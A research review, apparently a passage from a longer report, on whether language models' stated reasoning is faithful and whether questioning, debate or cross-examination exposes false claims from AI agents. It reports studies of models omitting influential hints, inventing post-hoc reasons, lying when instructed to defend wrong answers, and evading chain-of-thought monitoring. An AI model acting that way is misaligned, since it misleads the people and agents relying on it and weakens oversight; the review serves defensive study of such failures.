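| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% / 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the easy science questions, the model would nearly always have given the same answer whatever reasoning it wrote first. That reasoning may be sound, but it had little effect on the answer.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning text helped the model in ways other than through its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so the model was not just benefiting from extra computing time. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly reduced accuracy, so the exact wording probably did not encode hidden information. But if changing the text changes the answer, that shows only that the model used the text, which may still omit other influences on the answer. They acknowledge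 that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning.

### Hints that reasoning models leave out

Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two of them by adding six kinds of hint to exam questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

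Young repeated the test with 12 models whose developers let anyone download them:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If it switches to that option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. Another model then judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

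Young found 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The share in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model used explained almost none of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more, with models acknowledging a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had chosen the same option before only 35.5%. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

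These percentages depend heavily on the method, so it would be a mistake to treat any of them as a model's honesty rate. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice that of Chen and colleagues, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. Judging the same answers by a different procedure raised his overall average from 69.7% to 82.6%.

For a receiver, the most important comparison is between the chain of thought and the final answer. A rougher keyword count found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but that seems too strong, since the prompt told them to select an answer and didn't ask for their reasons. Still, a receiver in an open system normally gets only the final answer, so it would usually not learn about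 the hint.

Planted hints are artificial, and researchers disagree about what it means when a model doesn't mention one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions with no planted hints. For example, a model gave the same answer to two questions with opposite correct answers, and argued differently for each. Reasoning models did better than other models but were still not entirely faithful.

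### Asking "why?" after the answer

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a challenge. The experimenters asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in more than 99% of the lists. They then placed a sentence at the start of the model's chain of thought, telling it to avoid Einstein. The sentence gave either an extreme reason, hatred of humans, or a plausible one, that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Afterwards they asked the model, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

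The table gives averages over 50 such questions, each asked 100 times per model and version. An answer counts as disclosure only if it restates the planted reason and presents it as the model's own.

| Model | Still named the item, extreme / plausible | Disclosed the reason, extreme / plausible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
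| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

The models often gave invented reasons instead of the planted one, for example that they had wanted a diversity of fields. Some of these would pass a soundness check, since a list meant to be diverse might well leave out a physicist.

The true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher, partly because the criterion is strict. Hao and colleagues also report as many follow-up answers as planted sentences, so the figures seem to include cases where the model had named Einstein and had no omission to explain. Including these cases would affect DeepSeek-R1's rate most.

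Qwen3-235B reported a planted reason 70.9% of the time when the reason was respectable, but only 17.9% of the time when it was hateful. The drop can't be only because the model was unable to find its reasons, since it could usually report the respectable one. A supplier's agent might similarly report a stock record that influenced it and leave out an instruction to keep the customer.

Hao and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Qwen3-8B while it was inventing explanations. This activity resembled a pattern associated with flattery (correlation up to 0.56) more than one associated with dishonesty (up to 0.41). These are the highest correlations for any question, so they are weak evidence about whether the model knew its explanation was false.

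Sometimes a model has no earlier reason to report. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten options and later asked which it had chosen. Its answers were spread over all ten, because the instruction had not made it choose anything. When the model's input did contain a secret choice, the model gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. Likewise, when the purchasing agent asks "why?", the supplier's agent may explain a decision that it never made in the way it describes.

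### How well explanations predict behaviour

The hint experiments are designed to find failures, so they show little about how useful an ordinary explanation is. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it.

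If the predictions are right with probability A₀ without the explanation and A₁ with it, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivers. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide.

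Some of that information would be available without asking the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The average score for the GPT-5 family fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other four families had smaller drops. The researchers take this as evidence that models know some things about themselves that outsiders don't. That seems right, but most of the benefit remained with reasons that had played no part in the decision.

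Between 5 and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predicting models to predict wrongly. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

Mayne and colleagues say their score describes the average case in a setting where models have no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. A supplier's agent seeking an order has such an incentive.

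### Reasoning that the model cannot do without

One reply is that models can easily leave hints out of their stated reasoning because they don't need to write about them to use them. Following the professor's opinion, for example, takes no working out. But a model planning a delivery through ten depots may be unable to find the route without writing down the intermediate steps, where others can read them, and hiding those steps would take extra computation.

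Lanham and colleagues' results partly support this. The model's answers depended most on its written reasoning in algebra, where it did badly without that reasoning. They also depended on it quite strongly in the logic questions, although reasoning raised accuracy there by only one point, so the gain in accuracy is not a reliable sign of dependence. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) also reports the effect in tests of eleven models.

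Evidence from the newest systems supports the principle, but for a narrower range of tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of coded messages in the reasoning and suggests that the risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks".

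But stronger models can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks Astra can complete without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded". A forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the limit at tasks that probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes, but calls this a rough guess. Lanham and colleagues found the same tendency in 2023. On seven of their eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion.

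The reply has a more basic limit for a receiver that issues challenges, because it concerns the reasoning a model writes on the way to its answer. When the purchasing agent asks why the part will arrive by Friday, the supplier's agent has already made its claim and needs no further reasoning to reach it. Promising Friday was also not a hard problem. The purchasing agent could ask for the reasons together with the claim, but it would still see only what the supplier's agent chose to send. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking a model to explain its predictions may influence what it predicts.

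### What a fluent answer is worth

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gives a reason not to trust a model just because it can explain a mistake well. Six models judged which of several answers a teenager had written, then learned the truth and explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 used the language of stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. For example, it admitted that it had taken enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. When the models judged without knowing the truth, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six.

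A fluent explanation can also rest on false premises. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looked at cases in which models accepted a misleading document. Llama 4 Maverick claimed to know the false information independently in 15.2% of them, or about 9% after correcting for errors in the count. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, the model wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, though no such village exists.

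A purchasing agent that gets a well-written answer may conclude that the supplier's agent can argue for Friday. It can also check each premise against other sources, and a premise it confirms counts in full even if the model added it afterwards. It should not judge the sender more sincere because the answer reads well. It also can't look up how faithful the supplier's model usually is, because no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, as Davies and Bearman found.

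The purchasing agent needs more than one case to learn whether a stated reason is the real one. If the supplier's agent promises Friday delivery because the part is in stock, it should stop promising Friday when its records show none. A buyer or auditor with access to the stock records can test this by comparing fifty promises with the records for the same days. If the agent promised Friday every time, whatever the records showed, stock was not its reason, even on the days when the part was there.

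## Whether questioning a language model exposes false claims

The purchasing agent can question the supplier's agent without learning how that agent's model reached its answer, but the purchasing agent needs to know whether its questions will keep it from believing false claims. Experimenters can measure this if they know the truth and the receiver doesn't. Since 2023, several groups have done so with people or language models as receivers, mostly to find out how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

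### Questioning a single informed sender

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested a set-up close to a challenge, called consultancy. The sender, or consultant, has read a science-fiction story. The receiver, or judge, has not read it and must choose between two answers to a hard question about it. The experimenters assign the consultant an answer at random, so half the time it must argue for the false one. In each round, the consultant can write up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 characters of quotations that the software marks as genuine. The judge replies with questions or comments, states how likely it thinks each answer is, and decides when to stop.

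The judges began with almost no idea of the answer, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. With human consultants, many of them from a university debating team, judges were right in 74% of sessions. This is a clear improvement, but every judge both saw quotations and could ask questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much each helped. Consultants who argued for the false answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

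When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right in 80% of sessions. GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for false answers, and judges accepted only 13% of them. They also rejected 26% of the true answers it argued for. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie gives a judge strong evidence that the answer is false, while a truthful consultant that makes no obvious mistake still leaves the judge in doubt.

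The human consultants often lied by leaving things out. In 52% of the sessions with human consultants that ended in a wrong decision, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a lying consultant. Careful questioning revealed the key evidence in some other sessions, but Michael and colleagues expect this to become harder when there is more evidence to search or the consultant is better at hiding it.

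### Adding an opponent

The same study tested debate, in which a second expert argues for the other answer. With human experts, debate raised judges' accuracy to 84%, and sessions took an average of 2.7 rounds instead of 4. With GPT-4 arguing both sides, judges were right 78% of the time, not detectably different from the 80% in consultancy.

Months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found the advantage with language models as debaters too, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the same kind of stories and had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, from which another model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time without hearing from any expert, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. The figures for language model judges were 48%, 54% and 76%. These model judges made more mistakes as consultants became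 more persuasive, but fewer as debaters did.

The story questions favour any method that gives the judge information, because the judge can't see the text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic, science and image understanding. In these tasks the judge saw the same question as the experts but was usually a weaker model. Judges again did better with debate than with consultancy, but little or no better than when they answered alone. On questions with images, they did significantly worse after consultancy than without help.

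Kenton and colleagues also studied consultants that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves, so their false claims were honest mistakes. In the text-only tasks without a source article, these consultants chose the right answer 84% of the time. Judges found them about equally convincing whether they were right or wrong. When there was an opponent, judges noticed wrong answers much more often but trusted right ones slightly less.

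*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised consultancy with assigned answers as a benchmark. A consultant that must argue for a false answer half the time is less trustworthy than most real advisers, which makes debate look better by comparison. Both versions are relevant to the purchasing agent, because a supplier's agent that wants an order may argue for whatever wins it, and one with a faulty stock record will argue sincerely for a false claim.

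Later results are less uniform. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people and models judged claims about COVID-19. All five kinds of judge did better with debate than with consultancy, and people were right 70.1% of the time after a debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. The judges answered each question before and after Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned answers, and they had no source text to check its claims against. The table compares these results with the earlier ones. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers without any expert, then the percentage after the session. For Michael and colleagues, the first figure is a guess.

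| Experiment | Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | People | 50 / 74 | 50 / 84 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as expert | People | 50 / 80 | 50 / 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60 / 78 | 60 / 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 48 / 54 | 48 / 76 |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51 / 49 | 41 / 58 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 / 77 | 85 / 79 |

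People in the new experiment learned nothing measurable from a single consultant. They improved significantly, in the statistical sense, after debate, but they started at 41%, partly because the experimenters had recruited about half of them for holding a false belief about the topic. Guessing after the debate would have raised their accuracy to 50%, so they may have learned less from the debate than the 16-point rise suggests.

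When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, to start from a true belief about the topic, consultancy lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75%. When it started from a false belief, consultancy raised its accuracy from 11% to 21%. The consultant seems to have moved this judge away from its initial belief in both cases. Other models reacted differently to debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy, for instance, rose from 85% to 90%.

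In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solves a programming task or visual puzzle and defends its solution to a weaker judge. The model is not told to lie, so its false claims are honest mistakes. In debate, a critic first states whether it agrees with the solution. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

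In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also did less of its own checking. Without a critic, one judge verified the solution itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31% and mostly summarised what the critic had written. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is still a hypothesis, since it rests on only five combinations.

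### What the judge's own questions add

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of asking questions, because a judge in consultancy also hears the consultant's argument. A few variations of the experiments come closer to isolating it.

Khan and colleagues let some human judges question the debaters between rounds, while others only read a finished debate. Both groups were equally accurate. In consultancy, some judges asked their own questions and others read a transcript in which GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions, and this made no significant difference either. For model judges, adding questions to a debate lowered accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect of questioning in early tests and left it out of their main experiments.

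When Khan and colleagues extended consultancy to as many as six rounds of questioning, model judges became more accurate. Truthful and lying consultants both became less persuasive as the questioning continued, but the lying ones must have lost more persuasiveness, since accuracy rose. Kenton and colleagues, however, saw no significant difference between one round and three in either consultancy or debate.

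Judges' mistakes in consultancy suggest why questions achieve so little. Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 74% of the consultancy transcripts they read, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a lying consultant, which quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that refuted it. The judge often asked for contrary evidence and got none. An honest consultant would have given the same reply if no such evidence existed, so the judge had no way to tell whether the consultant was lying.

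The purchasing agent would face the same difficulty if it asked, "Does any record show that the part has left the warehouse?" A competitor's agent that has seen such a record has its own reason to mention it, even if the purchasing agent doesn't ask the right question. This seems to be the main advantage of debate over questioning a single sender, at least when the sender can withhold the decisive evidence.

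### Cross-examination by another model

A receiver without its own evidence can still look for contradictions. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one language model asks another several questions about a claim, then decides whether the claim is true. On average, this method substantially improved the detection of factual errors. It works only if both models, especially the examiner, can follow instructions and reason over a long conversation. The examiner can also reach a wrong verdict through faulty logic.

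Questioning should work better against an agent that makes up its claims as it goes along than against one with a prepared story. If a supplier's agent invents a part's arrival date on the spot, it may give a different date when asked again in different words. But an agent that has stored a false date can repeat it as reliably as an honest agent repeats a true one.

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, proposed detecting lies by asking questions unrelated to the suspected lie. The method requires only the model's answers, not access to its internals. It depends on lying models answering the unrelated questions differently from honest ones, and does not test the reasons for a claim. A receiver would have to learn this difference from known examples, and could not assume that it holds for a new model or for one trained by its maker to answer such questions normally.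 Even a reliable detector of this kind would not reveal false claims that were honest mistakes.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, report tests that come closer to the challenges in the dialogue protocols.

1. The sender gives an answer to an exam question, together with smaller claims that support it.
2. The receiver, another model, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest part of the argument.
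3. The sender replies with further support or changes its answer.
4. The exchange continues until the receiver reaches a verdict or the rounds run out.

The sender normally tries to answer correctly, so its false answers are honest mistakes. The table shows how often the receiver accepted the sender's first answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is even harder.

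| Questions | Sender / receiver | True answers accepted | False answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

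On the science questions, Haiku's acceptance was useful evidence that Sonnet's answer was right. Sonnet's first answer was right 76% of the time overall, but 94% when Haiku accepted it. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones. Sonnet's first answer was right 19% of the time overall, but only 15% when Haiku accepted it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may lack the knowledge to check difficult claims and may challenge only the parts it partly understands.

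They also tested deliberate lies on the science questions by giving Sonnet the right answer and telling it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 lies, or 6%. When they also told Sonnet that the receiver was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, or 9%. The difference is small enough to be chance.

Haiku accepted a smaller share of Sonnet's lies than of its honest mistakes. The lies covered all 198 questions, including many that Haiku could probably answer itself, while the honest mistakes were on questions that Sonnet had found hard, so the gap doesn't show that lies are easier to detect. Haiku also failed to accept a third of Sonnet's true answers, which means part of its success against lies comes from a general reluctance to accept answers. The results don't show how many of the false answers Haiku would have rejected without questioning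 Sonnet, because it could give a verdict without asking any questions.

### When reasons make a false claim more convincing

A challenge can do harm if the receiver treats being given reasons as evidence and doesn't check them. Danry, Pataranutaporn and Groh (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested the effect of explanations on 1,192 people who judged news headlines with the help of an AI system. When the system gave a wrong verdict with a deceptive explanation, people believed false headlines more, and true headlines less, than when it gave only the wrong verdict. The deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. People who trusted AI less or were more inclined to reflect were not necessarily protected.

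People found a deceptive explanation less credible if it did not logically support the verdict. This is encouraging for the argument-based check, which can reject such an explanation outright. But a liar can easily avoid rejection by choosing false premises from which the conclusion follows, as the supplier's agent did with its two premises about the warehouse.

Longer conversations can also mislead people. Earlier studies used dialogues with language models to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) examines whether such dialogues can strengthen it. It cites findings that these models persuade people by presenting a large amount of relevant evidence. A receiver that keeps demanding reasons may therefore help a liar persuade it, unless the receiver can check the reasons as fast as they arrive.

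Language models have similar weaknesses when judging arguments. Khan and colleagues found that model judges preferred longer arguments even when these were worse, and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. In the visual puzzles of Elasky and colleagues, judges accepted more solutions, both right and wrong, when they saw a one-sided explanation than when they saw the solution alone.

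A group of model receivers may also talk one another into a mistake. Carro and colleagues had panels of models read a debate, form a view and then discuss it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time but switched from the wrong answer to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time.

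It is unclear whether the false arguments in the uniform panels were more persuasive or the judges with false beliefs were just less likely to change their answers. Either way, a purchasing agent that asks several copies of one model to discuss a supplier's claim gets less protection than one might expect from that many judges. Letting them vote without a discussion seems safer, since in panels of three copies, voting gave more accurate decisions than a discussion that had to end in agreement.

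### What separates success from failure

Judges are much more accurate when they have access to a source. In the story experiments, the consultant could choose its quotations but not invent them. When Khan and colleagues had the experts argue without quotations, model judges became less accurate, since an expert could now make up a different story in which the false answer was right. Judges that saw only the quotations did better than those that also saw the arguments. Kenton and colleagues also found that judges were most accurate when they could read the source article. If the purchasing agent can get the carrier's records, it may therefore do better to read them than to listen to the supplier's interpretation.

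The receiver's own knowledge matters just as much when there is no source. Haiku could use challenges to sort true from false answers on questions near its own level but not on much harder ones. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the weakest judge, a small model called Gemma 7B, did no better after a debate than when it answered alone, even when the debaters could quote an article it couldn't see. This fits the earlier result that a receiver with no relevant knowledge accepts a consistent story by default. But real models don't always accept. On the harder exam, Haiku failed to accept 68% of the false answers and 75% of the true ones.

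A more skilled sender has a further advantage when nobody opposes it. Human consultants deceived judges far more often than GPT-4 did in 2023. *Confirmation bias* reports the same pattern in another experiment, where judges agreed more with stronger consultants and so made more mistakes. Judges rejected 87% of GPT-4's lies, but current models are much more capable, so that figure should not reassure anyone building a receiver today.

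The kind of question also matters. Zhang and colleagues count a passed check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the sender answers. Suppose an organiser wants to verify that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two talks at once, and checks one requirement at random against fixed records each time. If the schedule breaks one requirement, each check has a 1% chance of landing on it. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, a faulty schedule passes one check with probability

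1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991

The organiser needs more than 300 checks to bring the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%, because 0.991ⁿ must be less than 0.05, where *n* is the number of checks. Each additional check also adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a correct schedule. If every check had a 50% chance of exposing the fault, five would be enough. The chance that asking "Why do you believe that?" exposes a lie is unknown, so even a hundred good answers don't justify a particular level of confidence.

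### How to test a challenge procedure

A builder can't rely on any of these percentages to judge whether challenges protect the purchasing agent, because they come from different tasks and models. The builder can instead run a similar test on past deliveries whose outcomes are known.

The test needs true and false claims from several kinds of sender. Some should be honest and well informed, and others honest but relying on a faulty stock record. Liars should know the truth and choose the false claim they think is easiest to defend. At least one group of liars should also know which records the receiver holds, because that knowledge made the check nearly worthless in the earlier calculation. The receiver must not know which kind of sender it is facing.

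Each claim should then go to separate copies of the receiver under different conditions. The comparisons in the table show what each step contributes.

| Compare the receiver's accuracy after | with its accuracy after | to find the effect of |
|---|---|---|
| The bare assertion | No message at all | Hearing the claim |
| The assertion with reasons the sender prepared | The bare assertion | Stated reasons |
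| An exchange in which the receiver challenges the sender | The assertion with prepared reasons | Asking questions |
| Reading the available records directly | The exchange with challenges | Having the sender select the evidence |

Most of the experiments described here lack the third comparison. Zhang and colleagues propose a version of it for human reviewers. One group would check the whole claim at once, another would check fixed pieces of evidence one by one, and a third would request evidence as it went along. The researchers would also record which challenges each reviewer chose, what evidence the reviewer received, which checks the reviewer carried out and why the review ended. This would show whether a claim that held up under questioning had also passed a real check.

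The builder should repeat the test while varying how much the receiver knows, for example by giving it no stock data, last week's count, or live access to the carrier's scans. A procedure that works only with live access may add little to the scans themselves.

False acceptances and false rejections need separate counts, because a single accuracy figure depends on how many of the test claims were false. The results for Sonnet and Haiku show how much this matters. If 70% of the assertions a receiver hears are true, and it accepts true and false ones at the rates Haiku showed on the science questions, an accepted assertion is true with probability

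0.7 × 0.67 / (0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.15) = 0.91

With the harder exam's rates, the result is 0.65, so acceptance would make the claim slightly less credible than before. The builder can put its own share of true claims into the same formula and weigh the two errors by their consequences. Wrongly accepting a delivery date may stop a production line, while wrongly rejecting one may only mean ordering from a more expensive supplier.

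A small test can make a receiver seem more reliable than it is. If the receiver rejects all 50 lies in a test, its true rate of accepting such lies could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. In one of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested on the science questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only eight false answers, and the receiver, a smaller Gemini model, accepted three. They consider eight too few for a stable estimate.

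Even a large test covers only the lies it contains. Zhang and colleagues point out that their figures of 6% and 9% apply only to two sets of instructions to the sender, not to every strategy a liar might use. The builder should therefore let some of the lying agents see which claims the receiver rejected and try again, as a supplier's agent could do over many orders. If the receiver accepts more false claims on later attempts, the first result overstates how well the purchasing agent will be protected in use.
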